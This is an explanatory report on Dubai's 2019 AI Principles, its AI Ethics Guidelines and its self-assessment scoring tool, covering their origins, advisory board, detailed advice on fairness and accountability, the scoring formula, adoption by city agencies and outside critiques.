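# Dubai's 2019 AI Principles and AI Ethics Guidelines

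## What Smart Dubai published, and for whom

On 8 January 2019 Smart Dubai, the digital agency of Dubai's city government, published the Ethical AI Toolkit, a package of advice on the ethical use of artificial intelligence. The toolkit has three parts. The Dubai AI Principles are four broad commitments headed Ethics, Security, Humanity and Inclusiveness. The AI Ethics Guidelines give detailed advice on the first, Ethics. The self-assessment tool is an online questionnaire that gives an organisation a percentage score based on its answers about one of its own AI systems. The whole package is voluntary, and Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* describes the guidelines as "recommended instead of compulsory".

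Dubai is one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose federal government has its own AI policy. The federal government appointed the world's first minister for artificial intelligence in 2017, according to *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* (Song, 2023), which an author at the Dubai agency wrote for a United Nations smart-city initiative. The 2019 toolkit is a city document, and the federal guidelines on AI ethics published in December 2022 drew on it.

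### The agency and its AI Lab

Smart Dubai began in early 2016 with the stated aim of using technology to make Dubai the happiest city on Earth, its assistant director general, Younus Al Nasser, said in the Express Computer interview *Dubai's unique approach to AI*. Late that year the agency launched Rashid, a chatbot that answers questions about starting a business, enrolling children in school or getting a driving licence.

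The agency also ran large parts of the city's data operations. In a call to potential suppliers, Smart Dubai (2020) described its "dual position as a direct commissioner of AI and wider city data governor". So the agency that wrote Dubai's advice on AI ethics was also buying AI systems and promoting their use. Most of what is known about the toolkit's origins comes from the agency, its staff or its advisers.

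Smart Dubai has since become Digital Dubai, and the city's government now uses more AI. In November 2026 the agency counted more than 90 AI applications in use at 20 Dubai government bodies, according to a report in the Arabic-language daily Emarat Al Youm, *دبي الرقمية تكشف عن تشغيل أكثر من 90 تطبيقاً للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

The toolkit grew out of earlier practical work at an AI Lab that Smart Dubai set up with IBM in 2017. Cities Today's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) dates the lab to March of that year and describes it as "a production line of AI use cases", where a use case is a particular job that a public body might give to an AI system. These jobs ranged over policing and security, land development, education and environmental services. Andrew Collinge, an adviser to Smart Dubai, wrote in early 2019 that the stages of this production line were planning, experimentation and stabilisation.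 The lab also trained public-sector staff.

Smart Dubai (2020) reported that the lab worked with the Dubai Health Authority on a system to detect when emergency-room patients were getting worse. The lab also worked with the Knowledge and Human Development Authority, the emirate's education regulator, on a service that helps parents find a school, and with Dubai Customs on a "risk engine" for customs declarations. A single ethics text for all of the lab's projects therefore had to cover both errors that could lead to a patient's death and errors that would waste some of a parent's time.

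Song credits the agency's AI Lab with producing the toolkit, but a UAE government publication names the Dubai Data Establishment. The Establishment was the agency's data arm, which Al Nasser also headed.

### Why the agency chose advice over rules

Aisha bin Bishr, Smart Dubai's director general, gave the main reason at the launch. In the announcement by Smart Dubai (2019), she said that governments, non-governmental organisations and companies all understood that AI needed regulation, but that the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules to govern it". She said organisations needed guidance in the meantime, and regulators needed to begin learning how to oversee the technology, without imposing restrictions that could stifle innovation.

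Smart Dubai also worried about fragmentation, because AI was changing quickly and each company was dealing with ethical questions in its own way. The concern had some basis, since the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, compiled by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, lists 167 sets of principles and guidelines, many of them from 2018 and 2019, with separate entries for Google, IBM and Microsoft. It also lists Dubai's text, as a government recommendation of 2019. A common text could spare the city's firms and departments from each writing their own, but it also added to the number of guidelines worldwide. Al Nasser said at the launch that the eventual goal was commonly agreed policies on the ethical use of AI "not just in Dubai but around the world".

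Smart Dubai also argued that vagueness about what counts as ethical AI could hold back innovation, because organisations might put off research while unsure what the government would do next. Voluntary guidelines only partly address that concern. A company can learn from them what officials currently regard as good practice, but it still has to guess what a later law will require.

People at Smart Dubai gave different signals about whether the guidelines would lead to regulation. In 2019, Collinge saw "no clear path to hard(er) regulation". A year later, Al Nasser hoped governments would use the guidelines as a blueprint for drafting "pragmatic AI laws and regulations". A developer could reasonably have read the toolkit as either a substitute for law or a first draft of it.

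Collinge also openly acknowledged the objection that ethical principles are too broad to mean much, and that governments would do better to teach their staff to exercise good judgement alongside AI. "We do not necessarily disagree with this point of view," he wrote, and he wondered whether Smart Dubai would still be working on its toolkit in three years' time. He argued for publishing anyway because a city is the right place to learn. A city agency is close to the people who build and run AI systems, while national and international bodies are remote from the systems they write about. The agency could use answers to the self-assessment tool to see where developers were struggling, and then improve its support.

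### The consultation and the advisory board

Smart Dubai prepared the toolkit through consultation and what it called a benchmarking exercise, though it did not name the texts it used as benchmarks in its announcement. In government, it consulted the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority, the Dubai Electronic Security Centre, the Dubai Health Authority, the Roads and Transport Authority, Dubai Municipality, the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority and the Dubai Land Department. The companies it named were Microsoft, IBM, Google, the telecoms operator Etisalat and the professional-services firm PwC.

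These are mostly bodies that would use AI and companies that would sell it or advise on it. The agency gave the names as examples, so others may have taken part, but it mentioned no consumer groups, civil-society organisations or residents. After the launch, it invited criticism from anyone working in AI and said it would revise the text as the technology changed.

It also promised an advisory board of leading AI and ethics experts to review the guidelines. The AI Ethics Advisory Board first met in March 2019, with two more meetings planned for that year. Smart Dubai (2019) listed the board's members as follows.

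| Member | Post at the time |
|---|---|
| Younus Al Nasser (chair) | Assistant director general of Smart Dubai and chief executive of Smart Dubai Data |
| Hessa Al Balooshi | Director of smart services, Smart Dubai |
| Okan Geray | Strategic planning adviser, Smart Dubai |
| Fadi Salem | Director of policy research, Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government |
| Marwan Bin Haidar | Executive vice president for innovation, Dubai Electricity and Water Authority |
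| Khaled AlRazooqi | Head of the artificial intelligence department, Dubai Police |
| Marwan AlZarouni | Director of information services, Dubai Electronic Security Centre |
| Cyrus Hodes | Expert group member, Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) |
| Bashar Kilani | Region executive, IBM Middle East |
| Hazar Alzaki | Head of government affairs, Microsoft Gulf |
| Selim Edde | Head of public policy and government relations, Google |
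| Erica Crosland | Senior associate at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland |

The board's member list is narrower than Collinge's description of a "deliberately diverse" group of academics, officials and experts in law, technology and ethics. Three of the twelve members, including the chair, worked for Smart Dubai. IBM, Microsoft and Google, which had all taken part in the consultation, each had a seat, and the Microsoft and Google members handled their companies' relations with governments. Judging by their titles, none of the members held a post in ethics.

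The board's remit was to advise on how to apply AI ethics in practice in Dubai, which policy instruments could adapt as the technology changed, and how the city might move on from soft regulation. At the first meeting, members discussed the board's vision, mission and objectives and settled a roadmap. Al Nasser said afterwards that the goal was an ethical framework of reference for the whole UAE. Smart Dubai's description of the remit included no power to stop a project or inspect a system, although Collinge wrote that the board would "govern" the AI Lab and the toolkit. Song describes compliance with the principles as decentralised, which in practice left it to each organisation.

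The board met in February 2020 and discussed improvements to the guidelines. A meeting in 2021 led to a training initiative for officials and other decision-makers, according to Digital Dubai's *An update on our next steps towards safe and fair AI*.

### The four principles

Each of the Dubai AI Principles is a one-word heading with a few short statements under it. In substance, as Song sets them out, they are these:

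- Ethics: AI systems should be fair, accountable and transparent, and as explainable as is technically possible.
- Security: AI systems should be safe and secure, and humans should be able to control them. They should not have the ability to hurt, destroy or deceive humans autonomously.
- Humanity: AI systems should have human values and benefit society. There should also be a plan for a future in which AI systems grow increasingly intelligent.
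- Inclusiveness: The governance of AI should be a global effort, and all of society should share the benefits. AI systems should promote human values, freedom and dignity, and should respect people's privacy.

That makes twelve statements, counting fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability separately. The AI Ethics Guidelines expand only those four, according to Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*. Security, Humanity and Inclusiveness have short statements but no detailed advice.

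Developers who want to know how to check a system for unfair treatment can look up several pieces of advice and some worked examples, but they have only one sentence to go on if they want to know how much human control is enough, or when a chatbot's answer amounts to deceiving someone. The statement about increasingly intelligent systems is even less detailed. It leaves open who should make the plan, what should be in it and how capable AI would have to become before anyone acted on it.

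The toolkit has only one statement on privacy, the last under Inclusiveness, which is surprising because the agency behind it was in charge of the city's data. The UAE federal government's *AI Ethics* (2022) kept the four Ethics headings and added a chapter on privacy, as well as chapters on safety and security, human-centred AI and the environment.

### Users, actors and decisions

Smart Dubai named three kinds of intended user. The first is government entities that buy or build AI to serve the population. The second is private firms, from startups to large enterprises, that provide AI systems to the government or to their own customers. The third is individuals interested in how AI ethics works in society and in city services. These individuals can learn from the principles and guidelines what to expect of an AI system, but the questionnaire is of little use to them because answering it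 requires inside knowledge of the system.

The detailed advice depends on a second set of terms, which sort organisations by what they do with an AI system and decisions by how much is at stake. The definitions that follow use the wording of the 2022 federal guidelines, but very probably go back to the Dubai text. Song records that the federal office worked with the Dubai AI Lab and referred to the Dubai guidelines, and Smart Dubai's questionnaire uses the same names for organisations and decisions. A footnote to the federal definition of bias is also a small clue, because it cites an online dictionary that the drafters consulted on 4 October 2018, four years before the federal text came out and three months before the Dubai launch.

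An AI developer organisation determines the purpose of an AI system, designs it, builds it, or maintains and tunes it, whether the organisation keeps the system, sells it or gives it away. An AI operator organisation uses an AI system in its operations, back-office work or decision-making, or to provide a service. The term also covers an organisation that acts as the system's business owner, obtains and prepares data for it, or decides whether a proposed use should go ahead. An operator may have built the system or bought it, and one organisation can be both developer and operator. In the federal text's example, a company that sells facial recognition software to a border force is the developer, and the border force is the operator.

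The traveller in front of the camera is an AI subject. The term covers anyone who uses an AI system, receives a service or recommendation from it, or is directly affected by its operation or outcomes. A person can be a subject without choosing to deal with the system or even knowing that it exists.

If a court uses software to compare a small claim with past cases and recommend a ruling, the Guidelines count the process as an AI system, even though a judge makes the final decision, because the software materially influences the outcome. A government chatbot that follows pre-programmed rules and gives pre-written replies does not count, but it would if it adjusted its treatment of customers by itself based on past cases.

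The questionnaire divides decisions into three classes: non-significant, significant and critical. A decision can be significant in two ways. It could substantially affect at least one person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, or have legal or similar effects on them, as when a company makes an employee redundant. Or it may be one of many decisions by the same system or organisation that together have a large effect on society or on groups within it. For example, a popular website may use AI to choose what each visitor sees. Each choice matters little to the visitor, but any bias in the system affects many people. A decision that meets neither condition is non-significant.

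A critical decision is an individually significant decision with a very large impact on a person or with especially high stakes. The Guidelines' example is a court's verdict on a criminal charge that carries a life sentence. The verdict transforms the defendant's life and sets a precedent for later cases.

Read literally, this definition leaves a gap for systems whose effects come entirely from scale. Only an individually significant decision can be critical, so a system that ranks news for millions of readers, for example, stays in the middle class however large its combined influence. The organisation classifies its own system in the first part of the questionnaire, and this classification determines which guidelines apply to the system and count towards its score.

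## What the guidelines ask on fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability

The AI Ethics Guidelines divide the Ethics principle into separate pieces of advice, some for developers and some for operators. Smart Dubai explained in its questionnaire that "should" marks a high recommendation and "should consider" a moderate one, which counts for less in the score. On a literal reading, an operator follows "should consider" advice by thinking about the step, even if it then decides against it.

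The detailed wording below comes from the UAE government's 2022 guidelines. Much of it, like the definitions, probably came from Dubai's. The federal government also adapted Smart Dubai's questionnaire, and the introduction in the UAE government's *What is the self-assessment tool for?* matches Smart Dubai's almost word for word, except that it refers to the UAE's guidelines instead of Dubai's.

But the federal office had nearly four years to revise the advice, and a few passages look like additions. One is an instruction to adopt a "Trustworthy AI assessment list". The European Commission's expert group on AI used the phrase "trustworthy AI" in its draft guidelines. The instruction also contains neither "should" nor "should consider", so it does not fit Smart Dubai's two levels.

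### Fairness

Most of the fairness advice concerns data. Developers and operators should not train a system on data likely to be inaccurate or unrepresentative of the people it will affect. They should also examine the data, test the system for bias and collect more data where some groups are missing. The UAE government gives the example of an organisation that trains a tool for screening job applicants on data about its existing employees, most of whom have the same ethnic background. The tool learns to filter applicants by name and nationality. Testing could have exposed the problem, and the organisation could then have balanced the training data or used only the relevant fields.

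Using only relevant fields may not prevent unfair treatment, because an applicant's school or first language can reveal much the same thing as nationality, and an employer that keeps no record of nationality cannot easily check whether its tool treats nationalities differently. Testing may also miss people who are absent from the data. In another of the federal examples, a relief agency uses social media to find the communities in greatest need after a natural disaster. Communities with few smartphones post less and are likely to get less attention, so the agency has to look for them by traditional methods as well.

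Algorithms should also avoid "non-operational bias", meaning bias that is either not a design feature of the system or not important to its stated purpose. This excludes bias that is both intended and important, such as a lending system's bias against people with a history of missed payments.

The distinction is harder to apply to a case from Dubai. *AI and Ethics in the UAE* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes work by the city's education regulator and a start-up called Nexquare to predict which students would drop out and how employable graduates would be. The data included students' socioeconomic background. If the developer included it deliberately and it improves the predictions, the resulting bias is operational, and the advice against non-operational bias does not apply. The bias may do little harm if a school uses the predictions to offer extra help.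 But a low employability forecast could hold back a graduate from a poor family, and Simmons & Simmons warned of the danger to social mobility.

An organisation also states its own system's purpose, so it can widen what counts as operational by how it describes the system. The guidelines limit this freedom with a more general rule that AI systems should not discriminate in a way that "could have an adverse impact". Taken literally, that rule would prohibit credit scoring, since every refusal has an adverse impact on somebody. Organisations have to find a workable rule between this literal reading and a purpose defined so broadly that it permits too much.

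According to the federal statement of the principle, significant decisions should be "provably fair", but the wording in the detailed guideline under it is just "fair". The UAE government acknowledges that fairness has many definitions and recommends that each organisation document which one it has chosen and why.

The choice of definition can make a large difference. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two districts, and 80 applicants in the first district would repay but only 50 in the second. If the bank could predict this perfectly, it might lend to exactly those 130 people. Applicants equally likely to repay would then get the same answer, which is one definition of fairness, but the bank would approve 80% of applicants in one district and 50% in the other. If it defined fairness as equal approval rates and still made 130 loans, it would have to approve 65 people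 in each district. It would then refuse 15 people in the first district who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who would not.

The bank could prove that it met either definition, but it could not meet both without lending to everyone or to no one. "Provably fair" can therefore mean at most that an organisation has evidence of meeting a standard it chose for itself. Under-represented groups should take part in the discussion, but no outside body has to approve the result.

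Developers and operators should also consider whether people in the same circumstances receive equal treatment. This leaves open which circumstances count. If the bank treats district as a relevant circumstance, it can give different answers to two applicants in different districts with identical incomes and debts and still report equal treatment. Organisations "could consider" a formal Discrimination Impact Assessment, before release and regularly afterwards, which might reveal such choices. That wording is weaker than either of Smart Dubai's two levels.

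### Accountability

Under the guidelines, the people who design, develop and deploy an AI system are responsible for its outcomes, and nobody should blame the system itself for loss or damage. Developers and operators should consider naming individuals to investigate harm and correct its cause, but the guidelines don't specify how to divide the responsibility. If a bought-in system wrongly refuses people, the vendor and buyer can still dispute whether the buyer's data or the vendor's model was at fault.

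Operators should assess in advance how a wrong decision would affect the person concerned. In the UAE government's example, a government service in another country automatically matches records to find parents who owe child maintenance. Because of misspelled names and missing data, it often picks the wrong people, who can face large bills, poor credit ratings and frozen wages. Correcting the mistake is then slow. If the service had assessed the effect of its errors beforehand, it could have set up an easier review procedure.

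Several duties become heavier as the stakes rise:

| Duty | Non-significant decisions | Significant decisions | Critical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Operators should consider a procedure | Operators should provide a procedure and tell people about it | As for significant decisions |
| Checks | No specific advice | Operators should apply quality checks at least as strict as for a human making the same decision | Operators should also use an external audit |
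| Expertise | No specific advice | Developers should consult experts in the field | Developers should also involve experts who can judge the wider effect on society |

The guidelines also say that operators should not use a system for critical decisions if it cannot meet "meaningful standards of accountability and transparency". This is the closest the advice under the four headings comes to ruling out a technology. Where a decision is about life and death, a human should verify it.

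The general principle is that all AI systems should be subject to external audit, but the detailed advice limits this to critical decisions. The guidelines do not specify who may carry out the audit or what it has to cover, and operators need only consider publishing the results if the decision is of civic interest. An employer that used AI to choose whom to make redundant would not need an outside audit, because the federal text gives redundancy as an example of a significant decision, not a critical one.

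Under the guidelines, people should be able to appeal against any significant decision through a convenient procedure. Operators only "should consider" employing people to examine challenges and overturn decisions, so an operator could offer an appeal in which the same software runs again on the same data. A firmer sentence under the explainability heading says that "the group or team supporting these models" must deal with challenges. But the people who maintain a model are poorly placed to judge complaints about it impartially.

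Operators should also consider letting people opt out of significant automated decisions. The guidelines do not cover what happens after someone opts out, such as whether a human would decide as quickly. A more unusual suggestion is the "crowd challenge", in which a certain number of complaints triggers an investigation of the whole decision-making process, though this is only something operators "could consider". A hundred complaints might reveal a pattern of bias that one refused applicant cannot see.

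The guidelines are not binding, unlike European Union data protection law, but they reach further in one respect. Simmons & Simmons pointed out that the EU's safeguards apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", which may exclude systems with some human involvement. The guidelines also cover AI that only informs a human's decision, so they still apply when an official approves each recommendation.

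### Transparency

Operators should tell people when an AI system has made a significant decision about them. This is one of the firmest duties in the guidelines and one of the easiest to carry out. It seems to apply even when an employee signs off the software's recommendation, although the wording refers to decisions "made by an AI system". In the UAE government's own example, a small claims court tells both parties that AI assisted the ruling and explains the decision.

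The guidelines are also loose about when people should be told. The general principle is that people should know when AI is making a decision about them, but an operator can meet the detailed guideline by telling them afterwards, when it is too late to opt out. The advice on impersonation is stricter, since a system that can convincingly pass for a human should identify itself first. For instance, a company whose AI agent makes phone calls for its users programs the agent to identify itself at the start of every conversation.

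Developers have less strict duties. For significant decisions, they should consider building in traceability, so that the key factors behind any specific decision can be identified. Where the model design allows, they should also consider logging the "decision journey", the series of smaller decisions that led to the outcome. For example, one technology company's medical diagnosis product documents each stage of its reasoning and relates it to the input data.

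Developers and operators should also consider keeping records of three things:

- where the training data came from, how they collected, treated and moved it, and how they kept it accurate
- the model design and algorithms
- changes to the code, and who made them

With these records, an investigator could work out whether a series of wrong refusals began with a new batch of data or a change in the code. Keeping them is only a moderate recommendation, although external audit of critical decisions is a high one and an auditor would need them. Operators have a firmer duty to document how the algorithm works and how appeals fit in, but that documentation describes the current system and would not show how it has changed.

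The guidelines ask organisations that deploy AI to be open about their data and algorithms "within the limits of privacy and the preservation of intellectual property". The privacy limit is easy to defend, since a bank cannot show an applicant the financial histories of the customers whose records trained its system. The intellectual property limit is more open to abuse, because the organisation that wants secrecy also judges whether it is justified.

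A vendor may also withhold information that the operator needs. In its chapter on safety, the UAE government suggests that buyers tell vendors in advance what testing, monitoring and auditing they will require, so that vendors cannot later object on intellectual property grounds. This would not help a department that signed its contract years ago.

### Explainability

Most people affected by a decision need an explanation in plain language, because the records that help an auditor are of little use to them. Operators "could consider" giving them a general account of how the system works, covering what data and types of algorithm it uses, what categories it can put people into and which features matter most. For non-sensitive public services, they could also consider releasing the source code if there is little risk that people will game the system. The UAE government gives the example of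 Predict, a tool from Britain's National Health Service that shows women with breast cancer their expected survival rates under different treatments. Its website explains the weight of each factor and the underlying mathematics.

People cannot tell from a general explanation why they got the result they did. A person whose credit card application is rejected might learn that the algorithm used credit history, age and postcode, but still not know why they were turned down. For significant decisions, the guidelines therefore ask operators to consider letting people request the reasoning behind their own case. Any available explanation should be quick to get, free and user-friendly.

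Where the technology does not allow a full explanation, the guidelines ask operators to consider a compromise. They can list the factors that counted most or offer a counterfactual, which says what would have had to differ for another outcome, such as "You would have got the loan if you earned 2,000 dirhams more a month." A bank can produce a counterfactual without knowing how its model works, by changing details of the application and rerunning it until the answer changes. Simmons & Simmons mentioned other methods, such as using a simplified model as a stand-in for the real one, though a stand-in can give the wrong reason in a particular case.

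U4SSC's *Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates* describes Dubai's commitment to make systems "as explainable as technically possible". Read strictly, this would require a developer to choose the more explainable of two workable models. The detailed federal guideline is much weaker. Operators should consider offering explanations as far as possible "given the state of present research and the choice of model". The phrase "the choice of model" allows an organisation to choose an opaque model and then cite its opacity as the reason for not explaining it. The opaque model might make fewer mistakes, which could justify choosing it, but the guidelines contain no test for whether the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of explainability.

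### A refused loan

To illustrate appeals, the UAE government uses the example of a bank that takes loan applications online. An AI system decides automatically whether to lend and at what interest rate, and customers can contest the decision and have a person review it. If the system refuses an applicant, the decision is probably significant, because it could greatly affect her finances, but not critical, so the bank needs no external audit. What she can find out and do about the refusal depends on how many of the detailed guidelines the bank follows.

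| The applicant's question | If the bank follows only the "should" guidelines | If it also follows "should consider" and "could consider" |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI make the decision? | The bank tells her that it did | The same |
| Could she have avoided an automated decision? | No | Yes, by opting out |
| Why did the bank refuse her? | The bank need not give a reason | She can request the reasoning, or get a counterfactual or a list of the main factors |
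| Can she contest the refusal? | Yes, through a convenient procedure | Yes, and a person reviews her case |
| Does the system treat people like her unfairly? | The bank need not tell her | Enough complaints can trigger an investigation |

The principle that significant decisions "should be explainable" favours giving the person affected a reason, but the guidelines that put it into practice are weaker.

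The bank in the example does more than the minimum, since a person reviews each challenge. But it requires customers to justify their challenge on a form, partly to deter those without a good reason. If the bank has not told the applicant why it refused her, she can only guess what to write. She might send proof of her income when the system had marked her down for moving house too often. So the appeal, a high recommendation, may be of little use unless the bank also follows the moderate recommendation to explain its decisions.

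United States law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, such as "length of residence". They cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score. The UAE government quotes this rule only as an example.

Even if the bank took every voluntary measure, the applicant would still not know some things. Suppose the system counted both her income and her district against her, and a change in either would have got her the loan. The bank could truthfully tell her that a higher income would have been enough without mentioning the district, which she would need to know about if she suspected discrimination. That suspicion could be reasonable because, as Simmons & Simmons warned, a credit-scoring system that learns from past lending can repeat past discrimination. She also might not see the bank's fairness tests or its chosen definition of fairness, since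 the advice is to document them, not publish them.

### Who judges what is possible

Many of the recommendations come with exceptions. Data should be accurate and representative "where possible", explanations depend on the available technology, and people should be able to opt out "where appropriate". There is a good case for this flexibility, because the same advice has to fit systems with very different stakes, and a start-up cannot collect as much data as a bank. But the organisation that benefits from an exception also decides whether it applies, and does not have to give its reasons to the people affected. In its questionnaire, Smart Dubai asks organisations to explain why they marked a guideline "Not Applicable", but nobody checks the answers.

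The split between "should" and "should consider" also tends to favour the operator. Telling people about a decision costs little and is a high recommendation, while employing human reviewers and explaining individual cases cost more and are moderate recommendations. External audits are an exception, since they can be expensive but are a high recommendation for critical decisions.

*Onus on EU to make AI ethics guidelines more practical*, an early 2019 commentary by another law firm, Pinsent Masons, criticised the Dubai guidelines for lacking "clear measures for those implementing AI to adopt", but described the practical examples in the self-assessment tool as helpful. Judging by the 2022 wording, the criticism is only partly fair, because recording who changed the code and hiring people to review appeals are both clear measures. However, the guidelines set no thresholds for how closely training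 data should match the population, how long to keep records or how many complaints should trigger an investigation, so a bank could wait for ten thousand complaints before investigating and still follow them.

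## How the self-assessment score works and what force the guidelines have

The self-assessment tool gives an organisation a percentage score and a list of important guidelines it has neglected. Smart Dubai meant organisations to use the tool throughout a system's life, from the first idea to maintenance.

### From answers to a percentage

The calculation has four steps:

1. The organisation describes its system and classifies its decisions as non-significant, significant or critical. The class determines which guidelines apply.
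2. It rates its performance on each applicable guideline. "Full" earns 1 point, "partial" earns 0.7, and "none" and "not applicable" both earn 0.
3. The tool multiplies the points by the guideline's weight, which is higher for "should" than for "should consider".
4. The tool adds up the results and divides them by the highest possible total.

The score is 100 × Σ(w × p) ÷ Σw, where w is a guideline's weight, p is the points earned on it, and both sums cover all applicable guidelines.

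Each guideline also comes with a checklist of possible remedies and some questions. These are not part of the formula, so a team could tick no remedies and still rate its performance as full.

Smart Dubai considers a score above 70% "decent" and one from 50% to 70% moderate. An organisation that scores below 50% should do more before it takes the project forward. Red boxes list by number any applicable "should" guidelines on which the organisation has taken no measures. It should also address those before going ahead, whatever its overall score.

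Smart Dubai warned that a score of 100% means only that a system meets a minimal set of guidelines, not that it is fully ethical. Those guidelines expand only the Ethics principle, so a system with a perfect score could still be easy to hack. The score also does not measure technical preparedness, although Song, who worked at the agency, describes the tool as a test of "AI readiness".

### A worked example

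Smart Dubai's explanation of the score gives no figures for the weights. The example below assumes a weight of 2 for "should" and 1 for "should consider". It also assumes that only ten guidelines apply to a bank's loan system, six of them "should" and four "should consider".

| Guidelines | Bank's own rating | Weighted points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "should" | Full | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 6 |
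| Two "should" | Partial | 2 × 2 × 0.7 = 2.8 | 4 |
| One "should" | None | 0 | 2 |
| One "should consider" | Full | 1 | 1 |
| One "should consider" | Partial | 0.7 | 1 |
| Two "should consider" | None | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 10.5 | 16 |

The bank scores 10.5 out of 16, or 65.6%, which is moderate, and gets one alert. If it partly follows the neglected "should" guideline, it gains 1.4 points, its score rises to 74.4%, which is "decent", and the alert should disappear. If it partly follows the two neglected "should consider" guidelines instead, its score rises by the same amount but the alert remains, so the percentage alone does not show whether a bank has an alert.

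The treatment of "not applicable" answers can affect a score as much as real improvements do. Suppose the bank gives that answer for the two "should consider" guidelines it has not followed. Its score stays at 65.6% if those guidelines still count towards the maximum, but rises to 10.5 ÷ 14, or 75%, if they are excluded. Smart Dubai did not specify which happens, but it used "applicable" to refer to the type of decision, which suggests that they still count. In that case, organisations lose points over advice that is irrelevant to their systems. If the guidelines are excluded, an organisation can raise its score by calling inconvenient advice irrelevant.

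The choice of decision class also affects the result. If the bank's decisions were classed as critical, it would need an external audit and advice from experts on the wider effects on society. If it had neither and each carried a weight of 2, its score would fall to 10.5 ÷ 20, or 52.5%. An organisation unsure of its class therefore has a reason to choose the lower one.

An organisation that answers "partial" throughout scores exactly 70% whatever the weights, because it earns 0.7 of each one. That is the top of the moderate band, so changing a single answer to "full" would make its score "decent". The organisation should also get no alerts. Another organisation that fully follows guidelines carrying half the total weight and ignores the rest scores 50%.

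So the formula favours doing a little about everything. That may suit a tool meant to get teams thinking, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well people are protected. A bank that sets up an appeals procedure but tells nobody about it might reasonably answer "partial" and earn 70% of the points, even though nobody uses the procedure.

### Who has used the tool

In February 2020, just over a year after the launch, Smart Dubai (2020) reported that the tool had assessed 18 AI use cases. The Roads and Transport Authority was responsible for 15, and Smart Dubai's AI Lab had developed the other three with the health authority, the education regulator and Dubai Customs. The announcement did not name any private company as a user.

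The transport authority was the first government body to adopt the toolkit and made it mandatory for all its AI systems. According to Smart Dubai, the tool exposed ethical gaps that the authority had not noticed, and staff said they had learned more about transparency and accountability. This is the most direct evidence that the tool changed anything, but Smart Dubai did not describe the gaps or say whether the authority closed them. Smart Dubai also reported 17,178 visits to its web pages on the guidelines, or about 950 for each assessment.

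The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) used the tool on 13 more systems and reported an average score of 89.95% in November 2020, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai’s Ethical AI Toolkit*. If every answer was full or partial, and f is the share of full answers by weight, then f + 0.7 × (1 − f) = 0.8995, so f is about 0.665, or roughly two thirds. If some answers were "none", the share of full answers would be higher, up to about 90% if no answers were partial.

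The high average is less surprising given what the systems do. Eight of the 13 deal mainly with equipment, networks and forecasts, such as a leak detector for water pipes and a controller for gas turbines. A leak detector doesn't make decisions about applicants, so it can't discriminate against them, and it hardly needs an appeals procedure. The other five include DEWA's virtual assistant, Rammas, and a system for detecting tampering, which could lead to a false accusation against a customer. DEWA gave no separate scores, so one system could have scored much lower than the rest. For example, twelve scores of 94% and one of 41% would give the same average.

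Dubai Police had also formally adopted the tool by 2020, according to Smart Dubai (2020), which gave no scores or number of cases for the force. In the same document, a call to potential suppliers, Smart Dubai sought practical tools for dealing with the "red flags" that assessments raised. For example, if the questionnaire showed that developers should explain their system better, Smart Dubai wanted to give them the means to do so, preferably a self-service tool.

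### What outsiders have made of it

Organisations gave themselves all of these scores, and government bodies reported them. Outside researchers have mostly catalogued the Dubai tool. For example, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021) lists the guidelines among several frameworks for checking systems against ethical principles, along with texts from Canada, Singapore and the European Commission.

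Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, included Dubai's tool among 63 toolkits they considered testing with 17 early-career AI researchers. The tool passed the first round, which selected toolkits for technical staff, but the team dropped it in the second, along with other toolkits from regulators. They looked for signs of recent use only after that, so the exclusion doesn't show that people had stopped using the Dubai tool. They tested toolkits from Nokia and MIT, and found that examples and open-ended prompts helped participants think about values. Dubai's tool also has examples and questions, but it may affect developers differently, particularly since it gives them a score to aim for.

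In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed AI governance tools for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, and included Dubai's among the self-assessments that produce a score. They warned that a score can seem "deceptively simple to interpret", and that tools can create "a false sense of confidence" unless someone evaluates how well they work. The warning was general, but it applies to DEWA's average, which has two decimal places and comes from answers worth 1, 0.7 or 0.

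The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tool Types and Features Chart* (2023) compares 18 tools. It lists Dubai's as having guidance, questions and a score, while Singapore's AI Verify also has a technical framework and software. A developer using Dubai's tool can report that a system is fair without testing it.

### What voluntary means in practice

Smart Dubai said it would not audit, check or regulate the results "during this time", which left room for checks later. It advised organisations not to introduce a system until it reached "a certain level of ethics performance", but the toolkit has no penalty for going ahead anyway. Under the licensing note, the user bears all the consequences of misuse.

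The guidelines can still be compulsory inside an organisation that adopts them. The transport authority requires its teams to use the toolkit. DEWA wrote policies and quality procedures based on the toolkit and set a minimum score for a project to count as successful. Projects that fall short get a closer inspection. The announcement does not give the minimum, and DEWA could presumably change it.

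Critics often object that ethical principles are too broad to mean much. Sadek and colleagues cite critics who find ethical frameworks too abstract, hard to interpret and impossible to measure by their effects. Collinge partly accepted the objection about breadth, but replied that publishing the toolkit signalled how important ethics was to the wider adoption of AI. This is a weak defence, since publishing any set of principles sends that signal. His better defence was the self-assessment tool, which he thought set Dubai's work apart from other guidelines.

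A developer can endorse accountability without doing anything about it, but will find it harder to give a vague answer about whether customers can appeal. The tool may also help educate staff, judging by the transport authority's experience. The ratings are still partly vague, because each organisation decides for itself what "partial" means.

Collinge also expected that Dubai might find other policy instruments that worked better. Several new instruments have appeared since, and they differ widely in how much they draw on the 2019 text and in whether they are binding.

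### The 2022 federal guidelines

Smart Dubai published its tool under an open licence so that other governments could reuse it. The closest successor to the Dubai guidelines is the federal text of December 2022. According to Song, the federal office referred to the Dubai guidelines, but the text's bibliography does not list them, though it includes documents from Google, Microsoft, UNESCO and the European Commission, among others.

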